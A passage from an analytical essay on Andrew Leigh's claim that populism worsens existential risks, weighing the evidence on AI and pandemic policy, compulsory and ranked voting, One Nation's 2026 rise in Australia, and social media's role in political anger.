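Two of the politicians Leigh calls populists have treated a grave risk as urgent. Under Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration spent billions of dollars on several competing COVID-19 vaccines and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew which would work. Some of that money was bound to be wasted even if the programme succeeded, so it closely resembled the insurance that Leigh wants governments to buy. The comparison of excess deaths captures almost none of the programme's benefit, because the data stop at the end of 2020, when vaccination had barely begun. But Warp Speed responded to a disaster already under way, and Leigh's complaint is mainly about preparing for disasters that have not happened.

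Bernie Sanders is a better counterexample on that point. In September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) describes a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI. In early December, he called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

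The bill has not become law, and a ban in one country might only move the work elsewhere. But Sanders has clearly not ignored a danger for being unfamiliar or uncertain. He also did not have to give up populism to address it, as 't Hart's account would suggest, because rich technology companies are the kind of elite that a left-wing populist likes to attack. If that is the reason, populists may be quick to act on dangers they can blame on an elite and slow to act on asteroids or natural pandemics.

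Governments without populists have also done badly. Belgium ended 2020 with one of the highest recorded COVID-19 death rates in the world, although it counted suspected cases more fully than most countries. On climate, Bernauer and Böhmelt write that "virtually no liberal democracy" is doing enough to reach net-zero emissions by 2050.

### Is populism itself the cause?

The harms done by left-wing and right-wing populists overlap only in part, which suggests that populism itself does not cause all the damage. In the European study only right-wing populists raised emissions, which suggests that the cause is something in right-wing ideology, such as nationalism or hostility to environmental rules. In Funke and colleagues' data the loss of GDP came mainly from left-wing populists, though right-wing ones also did worse than their doubles. The damage to institutions is more general, since the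 Tony Blair Institute reports that left-wing and cultural populists can be equally harmful to checks and balances. Institutional decline is therefore the harm most likely to come from populism itself, which is plausible because populists regard any limit on the people's will as illegitimate.

Polarisation is harder to separate from populism. *How populists fuel polarization and fail their response to COVID-19* presents evidence that populism increases polarisation, which is associated with higher excess mortality. On that account, populism causes deaths partly by increasing polarisation. But polarised countries are more likely to elect populists, so part of the association between populism and polarisation may run in the other direction.

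All elected governments share short-termism, so it cannot explain why populists do worse than others, but it could still do more harm overall than populism does. In his review for the Independent Institute, Coyne objects that Leigh barely discusses special interest groups or regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. These can serve narrow interests, such as those of an oil or AI company, whatever the ideology of the people in power.

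Coyne also thinks Leigh assumes that leaders shape what voters want, when it may be the other way round. If voters want populist policies, a conventional politician who hopes to win will offer some of them. For example, the UK Independence Party never held national office, but its pressure helped bring about the referendum that took Britain out of the European Union. This weakens the idea that keeping populists out of office would solve the problem. The comparative studies could also understate the effect of populism, because they count a government that has copied populist policies as non-populist.

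### How much risk does populism add?

Leigh puts no figure on this in his Lowy Institute essay, and the reviewers of his book report none. One cannot be derived from the comparative studies either, because they cover economic decline, emissions and an ordinary pandemic, not AI or engineered pandemics, which account for most of Ord's total.

Where the studies give the size of an effect, its impact on extinction risk looks small. The European Union produces about 6% of the world's greenhouse gases. If every member state had a populist prime minister and EU emissions rose by 4.3%, the top of the baseline range, global emissions would rise by about a quarter of 1%. Even doubling Ord's estimate of one in 1,000 for climate change would add only a tenth of a percentage point to the total risk for the century.

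AI could make a much bigger difference. Suppose populism raised the risk from AI by a tenth, from Ord's estimate of 10% to 11%. The total risk this century would then rise from roughly 17% to 18%. In a world of 8 billion people, a one-point increase in the chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so Leigh would be right to worry. But the increase of a tenth is an assumption, and no study supports it over an increase of a half or none at all.

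This assumption is also demanding when applied to a single leader. The average populist in Funke and colleagues' data spends a little over eight years in office. If the risk from AI were spread evenly over the century, those years would account for about 0.8 percentage points of it, so the leader would have to more than double the risk in that period to add a full percentage point. A smaller proportional increase would be enough if the damage outlasted the leader, or if the most dangerous years for AI came while a populist governed the country building it.

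## What remedies does Leigh propose, and would they work?

Leigh's remedies depend on why people vote for populists in the first place. In the 2021 book he gives five causes:

- Jobs: work is insecure and poorly paid, and some desperate voters turn to extremists.
- Snobs: the elites of the established parties don't take populists seriously.
- Race: fear of people who are different makes some voters receptive to racist rhetoric.
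- Pace: technology and culture change so fast that many people feel disoriented.
- Luck: some elections are so close that they could have gone either way.

One reviewer of the book suggested how luck could help explain populists' success, even though it should hurt them as often as it helps them. Many populists run and only a few win narrowly, but those few can then rig the system to stay in power. If that is right, a country can partly protect itself by making its rules harder to rig, even if it does nothing about the other four causes.

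### Measures against single risks

Some of Leigh's proposals would each reduce a specific danger, whoever is in office. He told Carroll that Canadian researchers had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered online, in about six months for about $100,000. He therefore supports a proposal by Kevin Esvelt of MIT to make DNA suppliers and benchtop DNA printers check every order for key segments of dangerous viruses. Evans reports that Leigh wants every nuclear-armed state to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, to take missiles off high alert and to cut its stockpile. For AI, he wants universal programming principles and eventually an enforceable global treaty. The machines should be "observant, humble and altruistic", watching people to learn what they want, acting in their interests and allowing for the complexity of human society instead of following a fixed moral code.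 Leigh concedes that a race between superpowers might produce a superintelligence without these qualities. Evans finds the proposals unoriginal but worth repeating. Populists don't always oppose such measures. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for federally funded research institutions to use DNA suppliers that screen their orders.

### Changing how people vote

Leigh designed his democratic reforms mainly for the United States, and he considers compulsory voting the most radical of them. He told Carroll that Americans already have to fill in the census and serve on juries. He thinks Australia's fine for not voting, which is less than an hour's average wage, is enough to make voting a civic duty, and that voters then resemble the whole population more closely. Supporters of compulsory voting add that if a party's followers will vote anyway, the party has less reason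 to enrage them and more reason to appeal to the middle. Weekend polling has the same purpose on a smaller scale, since Americans vote on a Tuesday, when many are at work.

Leigh would also have independent bodies draw electoral districts. When politicians draw a district to be safe for their own party, the real contest is that party's primary, which a candidate can win by pleasing the most committed activists. Ranked-choice voting gives candidates a reason to appeal more widely, because a candidate who insults a rival's supporters risks losing their second choices. If nobody has a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the last-placed candidate and pass each of that candidate's ballots to the voter's next choice, repeating this until someone has a majority.

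Reform of the electoral college could stop a candidate from becoming president with fewer votes than an opponent, as Trump did in 2016. It would not have stopped him in 2024, when he won the most votes. Leigh's last reform is civic education and more active citizenship. He draws on the political scientist Eitan Hersh's complaint that Americans follow politics like a sport, cheering and jeering from the sidelines. Party labels matter less in local projects, so people have to work with their opponents instead of shouting at them.

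Carroll doubted that any of this could pass, because if one American party supported compulsory voting, the other would oppose it. Leigh agreed that change would be hard while almost three quarters of Republican voters believed Trump had won the 2020 election. Passing the reforms would require cooperation, which Leigh thinks populism destroys.

### Jobs, schools and Stoicism

In his November 2021 article on climate change, Leigh wrote that overcoming populism means addressing the economic grievances behind it. He proposed a fairer education system and renewable energy jobs in communities that depend on fossil fuels. For example, a wind or solar farm could take over the site and grid connection of a closing coal plant. Leigh told Carroll that this would bring construction jobs and "some maintenance jobs". But a solar farm needs far fewer permanent workers than a coal plant, so the scheme may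 do little for people who want secure work.

He also wants a calmer style of politics, based on the ancient Stoic virtues of courage, prudence, justice and moderation. This means resisting needless personal attacks and refusing to take televised shouting matches seriously. Leigh's model is Nelson Mandela. He argues that heated debate rarely helps people who care about the long term, and that angry left-wing populism is a poor answer to right-wing populism.

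Leigh admitted to Carroll that he had no good strategy for spreading Stoicism. He still recommended it in a November 2024 speech, but said it was harder to maintain as populism rose (Treasury Ministers, 2024). This difficulty is a serious weakness, because a politician who stays calm while rivals win votes with outrage may lose.

### Are the reforms too small?

't Hart calls the democratic reforms sensible maintenance, but far too small for the dangers described in the rest of the book. They remind him of *An Inconvenient Truth*, in which Al Gore followed 200 frightening pages on climate change with advice about lightbulbs and thermostats. 't Hart contrasts Leigh with the Israeli policy scholar Yehezkel Dror, who wants a global directorate of technocrats with the military power to enforce its decisions. 't Hart finds Dror's plan deeply controversial but at least proportionate to the dangers.

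Whether a remedy matches the scale of the risk is a poor test of its value, though. A small reform would be worth having if it worked, and Dror's directorate would be dangerously close to the inescapable world dictatorship that Leigh fears.

The reviewer who questioned the role of luck has a stronger objection, that the reforms mostly fail to address the five causes. The book links the reforms to the causes in only one paragraph, which covers two of the five. Populists win free elections in strong democracies and then change the rules, so better rules may not keep them out. Leigh's November 2021 article partly answers the objection because it covers jobs and snobs. On snobs, Leigh asks for "empathy, not disdain" towards angry voters. The article offers much less on race or pace.

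Evans points out that Australia has had weekend polling, compulsory voting, independent redistricting and ranked ballots for decades. He accepts that these reforms may have spared the country some of populism's worst excesses, but he sees no evidence that they have produced the far-sighted and competent government that existential risks require. This objection goes further than the others because it would apply even if the reforms defeated every populist.

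### The evidence on voting rules

The best studies of compulsory voting use places that adopted or dropped it at different times. Anthony Fowler's *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout* (2013) compared Australian states in the early twentieth century and found that compulsory voting raised turnout by 24 percentage points and the Labor Party's share of votes and seats by 7 to 10 points. In *Does Compulsory Voting Increase Support for Leftist Policy?* (2016), Michael Bechtel, Dominik Hangartner and Lukas Schmid found that compulsory voting raised support for left-wing positions in Swiss referendums by up to 20 points.

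In Austria, however, Mitchell Hoffman, Gianmarco León and María Lombardi found that compulsory voting raised turnout by about 10 points, but they found no effect on election results or government spending. *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending* (2017) used elections from 1949 to 2010. The extra voters tended to have little interest in politics and no firm party loyalty.

Compulsory voting therefore reliably raises turnout and sometimes helps the left, so Leigh, a Labor politician, has an interest in recommending it. None of these studies measured support for populists. Brazil had compulsory voting when it elected Bolsonaro in 2018, and Turkey had it throughout Erdoğan's rise. Leigh lists both men as dangerous populists, so compulsory voting is not enough to keep such leaders out.

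The evidence on ranked ballots is thinner. For *Campaign Civility under Preferential and Plurality Voting* (2016), Todd Donovan, Caroline Tolbert and Kellen Gracey surveyed voters in American cities with and without ranked ballots. Voters in the ranked-choice cities were less likely to say that candidates often criticized one another. This supports Leigh's reasoning, but the cities may have differed in other ways, and local campaigns are very different from a presidential race.

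Alaska provided a more direct test in August 2022, when Sarah Palin, whom Leigh counts as a populist, ran for the state's seat in Congress. The Democrat Mary Peltola had 40% of first choices, Palin 31% and another Republican, Nick Begich, 28%. After Begich was eliminated, only about half of his voters' ballots went to Palin, and Peltola won with 51.5%. Peltola would also have won on first choices alone, so ranking didn't change the winner. It also failed to elect the compromise candidate, Begich, who the ballots show would have beaten either of the others one against one. Adam Graham-Squire and David McCune (2023) examined 182 elections in *An Examination of Ranked-Choice Voting in the United States, 2004–2022* and found that such failures are uncommon.

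### One Nation in 2026

When Labor decisively won the May 2025 federal election, Australia appeared to have escaped the populism of Europe and the United States. *The disconnect driving populist politics* (Wakeling, 2026) observes that eighteen months later One Nation was regularly polling first or second. A Newspoll reported at the end of November 2026 had it level with Labor on 27%. The party had won seven seats at South Australia's election in March and the federal seat of Farrer in May. Australia's voting rules had not changed, so they did not cause the rise, but they did not prevent it either.

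Wakeling blames a divide between urban, university-educated "insiders" and "outsiders" who live beyond the cities and have done badly out of social and economic change. He cites an analysis of polling from February 2026, in which One Nation's support varied hugely by age, place and education but was fairly even across income groups. More than half of its prospective voters put immigration among their top three issues. Snobs, race and pace fit this pattern better than jobs do. But people with good incomes can have insecure work or live in declining towns, so the polling doesn't rule out an economic cause.

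Victoria's election on 28 November showed how much ranked ballots can limit a populist party. One Nation took about 20% of first preferences and Labor 18%, according to The Queenslander's *‘Ready to govern’* (2026). Yet MacroBusiness' *For some a One Nation triumph, for others a deep disappointment* (2026) gives One Nation only one of the 88 lower-house seats. The party's new state leader, Colleen Harkin, said One Nation had about 46% of first preferences in the district of Murray Plains and still would not win it. Labor and Greens voters had overwhelmingly ranked the Coalition above One Nation, which let Coalition candidates overtake it.

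One Nation still had some appeal beyond its own voters. It received preferences, but too few to win more seats. The Tally Room's *Did One Nation really not get any preferences?* (2026) rejects the popular claim that it received none as false, and as misleading about the party's wider support. A count of first preferences alone would probably have given it several more seats, although parties and voters would have behaved differently under that system.

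MacroBusiness reports that One Nation is projected to win nine of the 40 upper-house seats, with five still in doubt, and says the party will hold the balance of power. That is 22.5% of the seats, slightly more than the party's share of the lower-house vote. Voters also rank their choices for the upper house, but each region elects several members, so a party can win seats without majority support. Ranked ballots therefore hinder One Nation mainly where each district elects a single member.

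Even there, they are an obstacle only if other voters rank the party low. In Queensland in 1998, One Nation won 11 of 89 seats with about 23% of the vote after the conservative parties recommended ranking it above Labor. As for moderation, Harkin complained that the Victorian Coalition had embraced net zero while its federal colleagues had abandoned it. Leigh would hope for the Victorian position from a party that needs Labor and Greens preferences, but the federal Coalition competes under the same kind of ballot.

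### From zero-sum thinking to social media

In recent speeches Leigh has said more about how voters think and less about electoral rules. In a September 2025 lecture at the Australian National University, later published by the Institute of Community Directors Australia, he discussed the belief that one group can gain only if another loses. He analysed the 2022 Australian Election Study, a survey of about 2,000 voters. In it, 54% said a few big interests run the government for themselves, 45% said immigrants take jobs from people born in Australia, and 23% said women seek power by controlling men. People who agreed with one of these statements were more likely to agree with the others, and supporters of One Nation and the United Australia Party agreed most.

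Leigh acknowledges that these questions may detect zero-sum beliefs better on the right than on the left. The questions are also somewhat circular, because the statement about big interests is close to his own definition of populism. But the lecture usefully widens his diagnosis by treating zero-sum thinking as something people of any ideology can fall into. In The Canberra Times' *The biggest barrier to nation's challenges* (2025), his example of zero-sum rhetoric was a claim by Peter Dutton, then leader of the mainstream conservative opposition, that migrants compete with young Australians for homes.

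Leigh's remedy is "abundance", meaning enough new housing, energy and opportunity for people to see that everyone can gain. He cites research by the economist Stefanie Stantcheva and her co-authors, who found that people whose families had moved up economically were less likely to think in zero-sum terms. His model is Australia's tariff cuts of the 1970s and 1980s, when ministers listened to workers' fears in factory lunchrooms and paid for retraining. Those reforms made the country richer, but the populist party One Nation first rose in 1997 and 1998, after years of growth, so abundance may have to reach particular towns and families before it changes their politics.

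Leigh addressed AI in *What Should AI Love?* on 7 October 2026. He warned of persuasive falsehoods and scams, and said that some designers of the most advanced models think a rogue superintelligence could end humanity. He spent longer on loneliness. In an Australian survey, 23% of Generation Z said they would sometimes rather stay at home with a chatbot than go out with friends. He argued that somebody has to decide which values come first in an AI system, and that the best systems would give people more control over their lives and strengthen their ties to one another. He drew on Pope Leo's call for a "civilization of love".

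He also said that AI systems in 2030 would be a hundred times as capable as today's if progress continued at its current pace. This matches his figure for AI agents, whose ability to carry out complex tasks has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take a little under four years. He proposed no treaty in the speech and did not mention populism, although AI accounts for most of the risk that he says populism makes worse. His practical suggestion was to support clubs, charities and neighbourhood groups.

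Two weeks later, in *The Anger Machine*, Leigh (2026) named social media as the most likely driver of political anger. He argued that inflation, inequality and housing vary too much between countries and that their timing doesn't fit the sudden change in politics, whereas social media changed almost everywhere at once. Feeds once showed friends' posts in chronological order. Platforms then began choosing the posts most likely to hold people's attention, which outrage does well, and later filled the feeds with strangers' videos.

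Leigh was speaking two days after a vehicle struck Helen Haines, an independent MP, and said early reports suggested a deliberate, political attack. According to The Point's *Big Tech* (2026), the driver has since denied acting deliberately and the case is unresolved, so it is not yet evidence of anything about social media. Police figures in the same article are more useful, showing that reports of harassing, nuisance, offensive or threatening behaviour towards federal politicians and their offices rose from 951 to 1,067 in a year. Leigh called these "threats", but the category also includes nuisance and offensive behaviour.

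The timing supports his theory less than he suggests. The number of populist leaders in the Tony Blair Institute's count fell between 2019 and 2023, while Instagram and Facebook were filling their feeds with recommended posts. Anger could still have risen while populists lost office, but in that case anger is a poor predictor of who governs.

Leigh wants safer online platforms and stronger community life. In a radio interview (Treasury Ministers, *Interview with Ross Solly, Canberra Breakfast, ABC Radio*, 2026), he said the government's proposed Digital Duty of Care would require platforms to offer a feed of posts from friends and family as an alternative to the algorithmic feed. He said only about 7% of what people see on Facebook comes from friends.

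A large experiment casts doubt on how much this choice would achieve. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, moved randomly chosen American users of Facebook and Instagram to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 election. The users spent less time on the platforms but became no less polarised. But other users kept the algorithmic feed, so the experiment could not show what would happen if a whole country switched.

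Changing what the algorithm promotes looks more promising. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) altered the feeds of about 1,250 X users for ten days. Those who saw fewer hostile political posts warmed to the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The effect is small, but the experiment was short. Giving users a choice of feeds would not help those who keep the algorithmic one.
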